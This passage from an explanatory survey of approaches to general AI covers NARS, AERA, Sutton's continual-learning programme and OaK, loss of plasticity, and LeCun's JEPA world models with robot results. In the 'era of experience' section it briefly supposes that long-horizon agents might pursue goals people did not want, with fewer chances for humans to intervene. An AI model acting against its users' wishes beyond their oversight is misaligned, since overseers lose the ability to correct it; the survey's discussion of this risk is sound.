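NARS runs on ordinary computers, but it has no theorem like the one that limits the errors of Solomonoff induction. This is to be expected on Wang's definition, because a system with insufficient knowledge cannot guarantee that the future will resemble its experience, and one with insufficient time cannot check every alternative. It is therefore fair not to demand a proof of optimality, but the case for NARS then depends on experiments. These would have to show that it handles unforeseen tasks better than other systems with the same experience and computing time. The raven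 example shows that its logic is reasonable, but not that the logic is enough for general intelligence.

### AERA

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, is also designed to work with limited resources but puts more emphasis on cause and effect. According to the project's description, which Wang quotes, its designers write only a small "seed" of code. The agent then interacts with the world and builds many small models of what causes what. It uses them to predict what will happen and to work back from a goal to actions that might achieve it. A scheduler runs many lines of reasoning in parallel, gives priority to the more valuable ones, and lets new events interrupt a plan. The developers say AERA learns complex tasks in any domain, handles novelty better than contemporary AI systems, and can improve itself within limits they set. These are much larger claims than Veness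 and colleagues made for their Pacman player, but the description includes no scores to support them.

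## The case for learning continually from experience

AIXI, NARS and AERA keep learning for as long as they run. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of requiring this of AI systems. He and his former student David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, hold that an intelligent agent learns throughout its life from its own actions and their results. Sutton thinks LLMs leave out most of intelligence because they are trained on human text and their weights then stay fixed.

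Like Hutter, Sutton hopes for a short, general design. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as imagining a core of about five pages of code. Unlike AIXI, his agent has limited computing power and operates in a world far more complicated than itself.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In 1973 Lighthill concluded from the chess programs of the day that success in AI comes from human knowledge of a particular subject. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the decades since. He argues that general methods that can use more computing power win in the long run, by a large margin. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing gains most by building in what they know about the problem. But computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and a program full of special knowledge is often too complicated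 to make good use of the extra power, while search and learning can use almost any amount of it.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. Deep search beat Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other shapes.

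The cases in Sutton's essay are less clear-cut than he suggests. People had built a great deal of chess knowledge into Deep Blue's scoring function. Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems also depend on human ingenuity, for example in networks designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton mentions that design feature himself but treats it as a small exception. The lesson is therefore about how much to build in, and the essay gives no rule for deciding that.

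Many people have taken the essay as an argument for LLMs. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this reading to Sutton, arguing that training on text is the only scalable way anyone has found to use vast amounts of computing to learn about the world. Sutton agreed that LLMs use massive computation, but said that they also build in a lot of human knowledge and can grow only until they have used up the data on the internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another example of the losing approach the essay describes.

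The essay supports both readings. It praises speech recognition systems that learn from "huge training sets", which people had to produce, and LLMs also learn from data instead of having researchers write in their knowledge by hand. But the essay ends by calling for agents that can discover as we do, rather than agents that contain what we have discovered, and Sutton's later work pursues that goal.

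### The Alberta Plan and the big world

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) turned this outlook into a research programme for the following five to ten years. They now listed training on human-labelled data among the methods that do not scale. Their agent learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards.

The plan's most distinctive principle is temporal uniformity, which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike, with no training period. If the agent learns, plans or forms new concepts at all, it does so continually. If it slows its learning about something that seems stable, it must be able to speed up again when that thing changes.

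Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent should never stop learning because of what they call the big world hypothesis. The world contains other minds as complex as the agent's own, so no agent can hold an accurate model of all of it. AIXI has a similar difficulty when its environment contains a copy of itself. An agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world the agent is in. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what particular clients and colleagues want, which nobody could have taught in advance.

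In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argued that artificial training data cannot fill the gap, because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. His interviewer pointed out that some companies successfully train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to build the simulator and correct it whenever it proves wrong. He would rather have the agent learn and correct its own simulator. Javed's argument is good on cost and on tasks that no engineer has studied, but he effectively concedes that simulation can work where a company is willing to pay for it.

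The plan has twelve steps. The first two concern learning and finding useful features in simple prediction problems. The next four extend this to streams of events and to choosing actions, three more add planning, and the last three combine everything into prototype agents. According to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, Sutton describes the plan as a retreat because it isolates each problem in the simplest setting where it occurs.

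### The era of experience

By 2025 LLMs were far more capable, and Silver and Sutton (2025) directed the argument at them in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They granted that human data had given AI a breadth that reinforcement learning never had. Earlier reinforcement learning agents had mastered Go, chess and many video games, but those were simulations with precise rewards, and the methods did not carry over to open-ended real-world problems. When the field turned to human data, however, it lost the ability of programs such as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, to discover strategies that no human had taught them.

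Silver and Sutton expected high-quality human data to run out soon, and pointed out that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They proposed that agents should have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, act directly in the world, learn from rewards from the world, and plan using their own predictions of the effects of their actions.

The change in rewards matters most. Suppose an assistant suggests a cake recipe. If its reward is the score an expert gives after reading the recipe, it can never learn that a recipe is better than the expert thinks. It can learn this if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted. Both rewards come from a person, but only the second measures a consequence of the recipe. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning. A machine trained to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events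 by spirits, and only experiments could have shown it a better way to explain them.

They also considered how a user would direct such an agent. A request to get fitter might become a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the system would adjust that reward if the user was unhappy with the results. They acknowledged that the agent might still not do what people want, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own.

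### OaK in a world of two rooms

Sutton's design for such an agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option, such as "walk to the door", is a reusable way of acting with a rule for when to stop. The knowledge is what the agent has learned about the results of its options. The Alberta Plan included an early version, and Sutton presented a fuller one in 2025.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the central steps in a very small grid world with two rooms joined by a single gap, called the hallway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway is a field of cells where each step gives a reward of −1. Every step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.99, and the best route, which goes around the field, is worth 0.99^17, or about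 0.843.

To follow the arithmetic, suppose that the hallway is 10 moves from the start by the detour, or 6 by the direct route, with 4 of those in the field. An OaK agent would go through these steps:

1. It constructs a feature, which is a number that describes some aspect of its situation. Here the feature is 1 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making the feature high while collecting as much ordinary reward as possible. Stopping in the hallway earns a bonus, so the detour is worth about 0.9 and the direct route about −3.
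3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, by trial and error. The option is to take the detour and stop in the hallway.
4. It learns a model of the option. From the start, the option ends in the hallway, collects no reward on the way, and reduces the value of anything later to 0.99^10, or 0.904 of what it would be.
5. It plans with the model. If the agent knows that the hallway is worth 0.932, it can multiply this by 0.904 and find at once that the start is worth 0.843. With a model of single moves only, it would have to work back through ten cells.

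In the experiment, planning with this option was much faster than planning with single moves. An option that took the shortest path to the hallway and ignored the reward made planning slower than planning without any option. It led through the bad cells, so it was rarely part of a good plan, but the planner still had to consider it.

A feature is worth making into a subtask only if its value to the agent changes. Reaching the refrigerator matters a lot to a hungry person and little to anyone else, so it helps to know the way before getting hungry. Sutton compares the process to a baby who moves from toy to toy and tries to make each one repeat its sound. Nobody sets these problems for the baby, and solving them gives it skills and predictions it can use later.

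In the complete design, the agent runs all five steps at once for many features and keeps checking which features, options and models are useful. If planning never uses an option's model, the agent deletes the option and tries a subtask based on another feature. New features can build on old ones, which is how Sutton hopes the agent will get from muscle movements to ideas such as taking a flight to another city.

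The two-room experiment is much more modest. Sutton, Machado and colleagues supplied the feature, ran the steps one after another, and gave the planner accurate models in this comparison. The full design still lacks several algorithms:

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Construct features | Many ideas for combining old features into new ones | A reliable way to generate useful ones |
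| Set subtasks | A formula, once the agent has good features | A reliable ranking of features by usefulness |
| Learn options | Standard algorithms for small problems | Deep networks that can keep learning |
| Learn models | The same algorithms, given the options | The same, in large and changing worlds |
| Plan | Methods that work in small worlds | An effective general method when models are approximate and events uncertain |

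Sutton told his MIT audience in May 2026 that the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he had no large-scale example of OaK to show them.

### Why neural networks stop learning

Neural networks fail at continual learning in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, training on something new overwrites old skills. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the main evidence for the second problem in *Nature* in 2024.

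In one test, a network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. A lecture from McGill University (2026) describes another test, in which an 18-layer network learned to distinguish 5 classes of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate at first, but by the end it was about 5 per cent less accurate than the one trained from scratch. Many of its units had become dormant, meaning active less than 1 per cent of the time. There was a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep walking as the friction of the ground changed.

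Sutton's explanation is that a new network's random weights give it variety that helps it learn, and ordinary training, called backpropagation, gradually removes this variety. Continual backpropagation trains the network in the same way but also keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones. It estimates a unit's usefulness from how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer. A new unit initially has no effect on the network's output, so adding it does no damage, and the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. In the picture test, replacing about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates preserved most of the network's ability to learn, and worked better than shrinking the weights or adding noise to all of them.

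These results show that standard training can fail over a long series of changes. But the networks were small by current standards, and a company that has kept its data can avoid the problem by training a new network on it. Retraining is expensive, and it is impossible for an agent that must learn from a single stream of experience without storing it.

Continual backpropagation does not by itself prevent forgetting. For that, Sutton wants every weight to have its own step size, which determines how far an error can move it. In the simplest case, the rule for weight *i* is

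change in weight = *α*ᵢ × error × *x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the input to that weight and *α*ᵢ is its step size. Suppose that the error is 2 and two inputs are both 1, but only the first input is relevant. With a shared step size of 0.1, both weights move by 0.2, so the second one learns noise. With step sizes of 0.2 and 0.001, they move by 0.4 and 0.002. If most weights in a large network have tiny step sizes, a new example leaves most of what the network knows intact.

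The agent has to learn the step sizes too. Sutton's IDBD algorithm, from 1992, raises a weight's step size when successive errors push the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they push it back and forth. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning in deployed systems, cites evidence from 2024 that Adam and RMSProp, two of the most widely used training methods, were unsuitable for adapting step sizes even in a simple continual problem. Sutton and Javed have since extended IDBD to neural networks. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, their version learned the real pattern in noisy data, while standard training learned the noise. This is progress on one component, but an agent that builds its own concepts is still a long way off.

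### The laboratories

Sutton has pursued this work through several organisations. DeepMind closed the Alberta office he had co-founded, and Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported his plan for a non-profit that would carry out the Alberta Plan. He and Javed also worked at Keen Technologies, which the game programmer John Carmack founded. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated a Keen system that learned Atari games on a real console, using a camera to watch the screen and motors to move the joystick. Unlike a simulator, a real console keeps running while the agent computes its next action, so the system had to cope with delays that most research avoids.

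In 2026 Sutton and Javed left to start Oak Lab. In BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton says he agrees with Keen about learning from experience but wants "fundamentally new ideas" in place of current deep learning. Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with present technology, because storing that many weights would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. He thinks it could become feasible in five to ten years. The work on step sizes was the lab's first published research.

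Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, one of the new companies seeking systems that learn continuously (Fortune, 2026). The strongest evidence for his approach is the series of game programs he helped to build at DeepMind. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess and Go without learning from human games. But Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that MuZero, a later program in the series, had to train separately for each game, which made it a general method for producing narrow systems. Sutton replied that its developers had not been trying to make one agent for every game, and that a person meets chess and Atari as different situations in a single world. That is a fair account of their aims, but it means the game programs are not evidence that one agent can learn to handle such different situations.

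### The reply that LLMs already learn from experience

LLMs now learn from the results of their own actions as well as by imitating people. In one common method, a model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the steps in the four above-average attempts more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it may find methods that were not in its training text.

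Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They wrote that the era of experience might already have begun with such models. Their main example was AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They also mentioned models that improve at coding by running their programs and seeing what happens.

When Patel raised the gold medal that an LLM had won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics is different because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He is right about the difference, but it does not support his broader claim in the same interview that LLMs have no goal and only mimic people. A model trained on whether its programs run has had a goal and has received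 feedback on its failures from something other than human opinion.

Patel argued that LLMs are a good starting point for learning from experience, because imitation gives them sensible first attempts. Sutton answered that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to more scalable methods. That historical pattern does not show that combining imitation with learning from experience must fail, and AlphaProof combined them successfully. Javed, whose complaint is narrower, accepts any amount of training beforehand but says the big disagreement is that developers "don't let them learn after that".

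Whether LLMs learn during use depends on what counts as learning. In a footnote to their paper, Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as adaptation by any means, including using feedback in the model's current context. By that definition, an LLM agent that tries something, reads the error message and tries something else is learning from experience, even though its weights stay fixed.

The harder question is whether such feedback, or saved notes, can replace a change in the network when the task demands a new skill. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years some learn to do it by watching their feet, a skill that a written reminder to look down would not be enough to give them.

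Some companies change the weights of models already in use. Javed cites the coding tool Cursor, which collects data from many users and then updates its model in one batch. The large batch helps prevent forgetting, but it does not let one user teach a personal copy something specific. He does not think developers could fix this by applying the new algorithms to an existing LLM, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge. If he is right, a laboratory would have to train a new model from scratch to find out whether the approach works at that scale.

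## The case for modelling the physical world

Sutton wants agents that learn by acting. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks a machine should learn most of what it knows by watching, because trial and error in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. He thinks general intelligence depends on knowing how the world behaves, which a machine cannot learn from text alone.

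A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast leads to a bad outcome. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) attributes the difference to the teenager's world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the teenager's own actions. Babies build theirs mostly by observation. At around nine months, for example, they learn that unsupported objects fall (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, 2022). LeCun suggests that common sense is a collection of such models.

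### An agent with six modules

LeCun's paper is a proposal for a complete agent, which has six parts:

- a perception module, which estimates the current state of the world from the sensors
- a world model, which fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of possible actions
- a cost module, which gives each state a number for how bad it is for the agent
- an actor, which looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost
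- a short-term memory for current and predicted states
- a configurator, which sets up the other five for the task at hand

The actor proposes some actions, the world model predicts what would follow, and the cost module scores the result. The actor revises its proposal until it can find nothing better, then the agent carries out the first action and starts again. Designers fix the part of the cost module that covers basic drives, such as avoiding damage. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.

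LeCun calls this a cognitive architecture, but unlike in Soar, neural networks learn nearly everything except the basic drives. He assumes every module is differentiable, meaning the system can calculate how a small change in any module's output would affect the final cost. It can use that information to train the modules and to improve a plan.

Rewards have a small role in the design. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that reward is enough for intelligence, and LeCun's paper has a section called "Reward is not enough". A reward is a single number and carries little information, so an agent that learns from rewards alone needs a great many trials. Predicting what a camera will show next gives the agent far more to learn from, and the agent can do this without acting.

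LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal because he could not specify how it would break a complex task into subgoals.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

The world model is the most complex module. LeCun thinks it should not be trained to predict the next frames of videos, though that is the obvious method. Nobody can predict the exact position of every leaf on a windy day or every ripple on a pond, and a model trained to do so will waste a lot of resources on details that don't matter.

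His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose *x* is a clip of a car approaching a fork in the road, and *y* is the clip that follows.

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, receives *x* and turns it into a list of numbers, *s*ₓ. This representation might cover the car's position, direction and speed.
2. A second encoder receives *y* and produces *s*ᵧ in the same way.
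3. A predictor receives *s*ₓ but never sees *y*. It may also receive a latent variable, *z*, which stands for whatever *x* leaves open. Here *z* could be 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right.
4. The predictor outputs its estimate of *s*ᵧ, and the training error is the distance *D* between the two:

error = *D*(*s*ᵧ, Pred(*s*ₓ, *z*))

A JEPA measures its prediction error as a distance between representations, so the encoders can leave out the trees beside the road, and the predictor isn't penalised for failing to predict where the leaves will be. If the error were a sum over pixels, the trees could easily count for more than the car. As a result, however, a JEPA can't easily produce a picture of the future the way a video generator does.

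LeCun also wanted to stack JEPAs in a hierarchy, with higher levels predicting further into the future in less detail. Someone who sees a cook start on crêpes, for example, can predict that flour, eggs and milk will come out, then a pan, but can predict the path of the cook's hand only a moment ahead.

### How training collapses

Encoders that can leave out some details can also leave out everything. If both encoders produce the same constant output whatever the video shows, the predictor can reach zero error by repeating that constant, and the system learns nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A pixel predictor avoids this failure because its target is the video's actual pixels, which training cannot change.

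One remedy is to include mismatched pairs of clips in the training and require a large error on them. LeCun objects that the number of mismatched pairs needed can grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He prefers to add terms to the training objective that force the representations to be informative. One such method, VICReg, requires each number in the representation to vary enough from example to example, and discourages the numbers from duplicating one another. A toy case with four clips and a representation of two numbers shows why it needs both conditions:

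| Representations of the four clips | Does each number vary? | Are the two numbers unrelated? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | No | Not applicable |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | Yes | No, the second copies the first |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes all four clips. The latent variable allows another kind of collapse. If *z* can hold as much information as *s*ᵧ, the predictor can copy the answer from *z* without using the video. LeCun proposes restricting *z*, for example to a few values.

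### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested much of this on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder with up to a billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Training hides patches of a video, and the predictor has to supply their representations. To prevent collapse, a second encoder produces the target representations. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's, and the training error does not adjust them directly, so the system can't simply make its targets easier.

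Internet video does not record which action caused what. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people were operating by remote control. The videos carried no labels for the task or for success. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next frame from the current one, the position of the arm and the arm's next movement. It plans as follows:

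1. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place, and the encoder turns it into a representation.
2. The planner draws 800 possible movements at random.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that each one would lead to, and the planner measures how far each estimate is from the goal.
4. The planner draws a new set of movements centred on the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds in all.
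5. The arm makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

Assran and colleagues ran this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on over a million robot recordings to imitate human operators. The table shows success rates averaged across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

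| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With so few trials, small differences mean little. For instance, the arm oddly did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one. But the gap on most of the object tasks is too large to be luck, and 62 hours is very little robot data.

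The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing each movement took 4 minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and the attempts to pick up and place objects all failed. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites this comparison as evidence that planning with representations is about 15 times faster. The comparison favours LeCun's argument, but Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos to the robot themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. A group that specialised in video models might have got better results.

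The arm needed a lot of human help. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. The researchers also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Planning further ahead was difficult because prediction errors accumulate with each step and longer plans run into the combinatorial explosion.

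### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun, who would like to drop the term AGI, left Meta to found the Paris-based company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. AMI says on its website that its founders believe real intelligence "does not start in language. It starts in the world." French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), which tracks the company's output, notes that most earlier papers by AMI's staff still had ties to their previous employers.

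*H-JEPA*, published in October 2026, is the most direct test so far of the hierarchy that LeCun proposed in 2022. Zhang, Terver and three colleagues, all of whom give AMI as an affiliation, trained up to four levels together, with each level's steps covering twice as much time as those of the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first state on that route becomes the subgoal for the next level down, and so on until the lowest level outputs movements.

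The best result came from a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to get through a maze using images. A single-level planner succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and a three-level one succeeded 73 per cent of the time with less computation. The improvement came partly from dividing a long route into short stretches and partly from the representations. The ant's legs swing back and forth many times while its body moves slowly through the maze. The higher levels have to predict further ahead, so they kept the body's position and lost that of the legs. This made it much easier to judge progress than at the lowest level, where almost every distant place in the maze looked equally far from the goal. When Zhang and colleagues used the same hierarchy of planning with only one kind of representation, the ant succeeded little more than half as often.

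More levels did not always help. Success in the maze fell to 63 per cent with four levels. The three-level version did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were short and left too little usable training data. The higher levels also discarded little in tasks where everything moved at a similar speed, including both simulated object-handling tasks.

Collapse returned in a subtler form when the team moved to varied videos of real robots. Their method keeps the representations spread out over many examples, and an encoder can satisfy that requirement by recording which room a video shows. The room is easy to predict because it doesn't change, so the encoder recorded the room and left out the robot. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a training term that requires the system to work out, from two successive representations, which action came between them, which it can't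 do if the representations leave out the robot. With this term, planning with two levels again worked better than planning with one, but the researchers only compared the planned movements with those of a human operator and have yet to try the method on a physical robot.

H-JEPA shows that a hierarchy of this kind can be trained and can be useful, which was one of LeCun's open questions. But a person still supplies the goal as an image. Neither V-JEPA 2-AC nor H-JEPA has an equivalent of the configurator or the basic drives, and both make a single prediction instead of using a latent variable to represent several possible futures. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that a version of JEPA that does represent this uncertainty has so far been studied only in theory and toy experiments.

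French Tech Journal also credits AMI with RoboJEPA, which came out the same week, but the paper lists Meta's research laboratory FAIR and several Canadian institutions. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They found that the prediction error *L* depends on the amount of computing used in training, *C*, roughly as

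*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*)

Here *E* is the error that remains no matter how much computing is available, and *A*, α and γ are constants. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the error of the two largest to within about 0.001, when the errors were around 0.2. Abilities also appeared in a regular order in simulation. Moving the arm to a position took about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, and moving it while holding something took about three times as many. Models began to get around obstacles at about 10^21, and none could push an object towards a target with less than about 10^22.

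LeCun's 2022 paper has a section headed "Scaling is not enough", yet his own architecture improves predictably with scale. He was, however, objecting to enlarging LLMs in particular. The fitted curve also leaves little room for further gains from scale, because the largest models were already close to its floor, *E*. Training the models to predict more steps ahead lowered that floor, so better methods still mattered.

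### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, also wants machines to learn from the senses, but he bases his design on the brain. The neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, contains many similar units called cortical columns. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) proposes to copy them as "learning modules". Each module receives input from its own sensor, builds its own models of whole objects, and can suggest movements. The semi-independent modules exchange information in a common format, whatever sense they use.

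A module stores what it has sensed at each location in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. It might record a smooth curve at one location and a handle at another. To recognise an object, it can move its sensor and check what it finds against its models, or it can vote with other modules. Suppose three fingers touch an object at once. One feels a curved side, which fits a mug, a bowl or a ball. Another feels a handle, which fits a mug or a jug. The third feels a flat base, which rules out the ball. No finger can identify the object alone, but the three together can, because only the mug fits everything they feel.

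Researchers have built a first version, called Monty. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that it learns quickly, that voting speeds up recognition, and that it needs less computing than deep learning, especially when it explores an object efficiently. When Monty learns, it changes only what it has stored for the current location on the current object. This should protect it from the catastrophic forgetting that affects neural networks, because learning about a jug doesn't change its model of a mug.

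These properties are useful, but they concern learning and recognising objects, a small part of what LeCun's agent is supposed to do. The study also left out learning without labels, which is central to Monty's design. *The Thousand Brains Project* calls Monty "a simple, first-generation implementation" and expects the same principles to work at any level of abstraction, but nobody has yet shown how a system that represents a mug by locations on its surface would represent an abstract concept such as a promise.

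### "Small data, big task"

Song-Chun Zhu, a former researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIGAI has chosen not to compete in building ever larger language models. The institute draws on research into human cognition, and its motto is "small data, big task". In a January 2025 speech, translated in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu argued that China should explore several routes to general AI at once instead of concentrating on models that need vast amounts of data and computing power.

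BIGAI's best-known product is Tong Tong, a virtual child who lives in a simulated environment. Zhu's team gives her values as well as abilities, which resembles LeCun's idea of built-in drives. The institute also designed the Tong Test. South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* describes it as covering vision, language, cognition, motion and learning, with nearly 100 specialised tasks and more than 50 general ones. The test also covers values, from physical survival to the interests of a group.

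Zhu told China Daily that Tong Tong has a "complete mindset and value system" like that of a child of three or four. This is a very strong claim, and a description by the institute's director is weak evidence for it. A three-year-old can find biscuits in an unfamiliar kitchen, so to show that Tong Tong is comparable, BIGAI would need to publish scores on tasks that the developers had not prepared Tong Tong for, and preferably give real children the same test. CSET considers the project credible because of its staff and Zhu's earlier work. That is a reason to take the programme seriously, but it is not evidence of what Tong Tong can do.

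### Whether language models already have world models

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun regards LLMs as a dead end. Many researchers would answer that a system can't predict text as well as LLMs do without learning a lot about the world the text describes, and that the newest models learn from images too.

In 2022 LeCun gave two reasons for doubting that larger LLMs would be enough. The first was that they reason poorly and that giving such a model a goal as it runs is "essentially impossible". This reason is much weaker now that people routinely give LLM agents goals in ordinary language and GPT-6 Astra has formed symbolic models of environments it had never encountered. The second, which has held up better, was that an LLM can express uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but a video model can't do the same for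 every possible next frame. That is a good argument for predicting representations when the input is video, but it doesn't show that a model trained on text has no world model.

A 2024 study of taxi routes gives the doubters better evidence. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of world models, 蒋 (2026) describes how researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. A person with a map in their head can answer questions about closed streets, so the model had probably learned something less useful than a map. Its accurate predictions on familiar routes had hidden this. However, the model was trained only on directions, so its failure is weak evidence about a much larger model also trained on street maps and text about closed roads.

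RoboJEPA's tests on a real robot arm come closer to a direct comparison. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0-FAST and π0.5, two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
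| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The models that use language did best on the hardest task and worst on the easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because their robot training data consists mostly of picking and placing, and rarely includes verbs such as "lift". If so, π0.5 had learned what usually follows a familiar instruction, and RoboJEPA had learned more about what movements do, which is the distinction LeCun has in mind. But π0.5 succeeded twice as often as the larger RoboJEPA at the task that needs the most steps. The comparison is loose, because RoboJEPA received a photograph of the finished task and the others received a sentence.

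Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, thinks "world model" has become a label for everything that current AI lacks, a criticism that applies to both sides. Nobody has established what such a model needs to cover, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

The two approaches are also becoming harder to separate. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM, and the combination had the best results of any model of its size on several video question-answering tests. The encoder was trained without any text, so it evidently learned things from video that helped in answering questions in words. Zhang and colleagues want to link H-JEPA's upper levels to language, so that a person could tell a robot what to do instead of giving it a photograph of the desired result.

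## The case that large general-purpose models are the AGI programme

Sutton and LeCun both regard ever larger language models as a detour, but many people at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, regard them as the main route to AGI. On their account, the laboratories took up the goal that most of the field had dropped, and they are reaching it by training one kind of model on more and more data with more and more computing power. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". He also said that OpenAI could already see its way to much better models that year, but that forecast does not settle whether text models will lead to AGI.

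### How DeepMind and OpenAI adopted the goal

Shane Legg links DeepMind directly to the AGI community. After working for Goertzel and suggesting the name AGI, he wrote his doctorate in Switzerland under Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. He then moved to University College London, where he met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, and in 2010 the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk beside San Francisco Bay that August, in which Hassabis said he would discuss approaches to building AGI, hesitating before he said the term.

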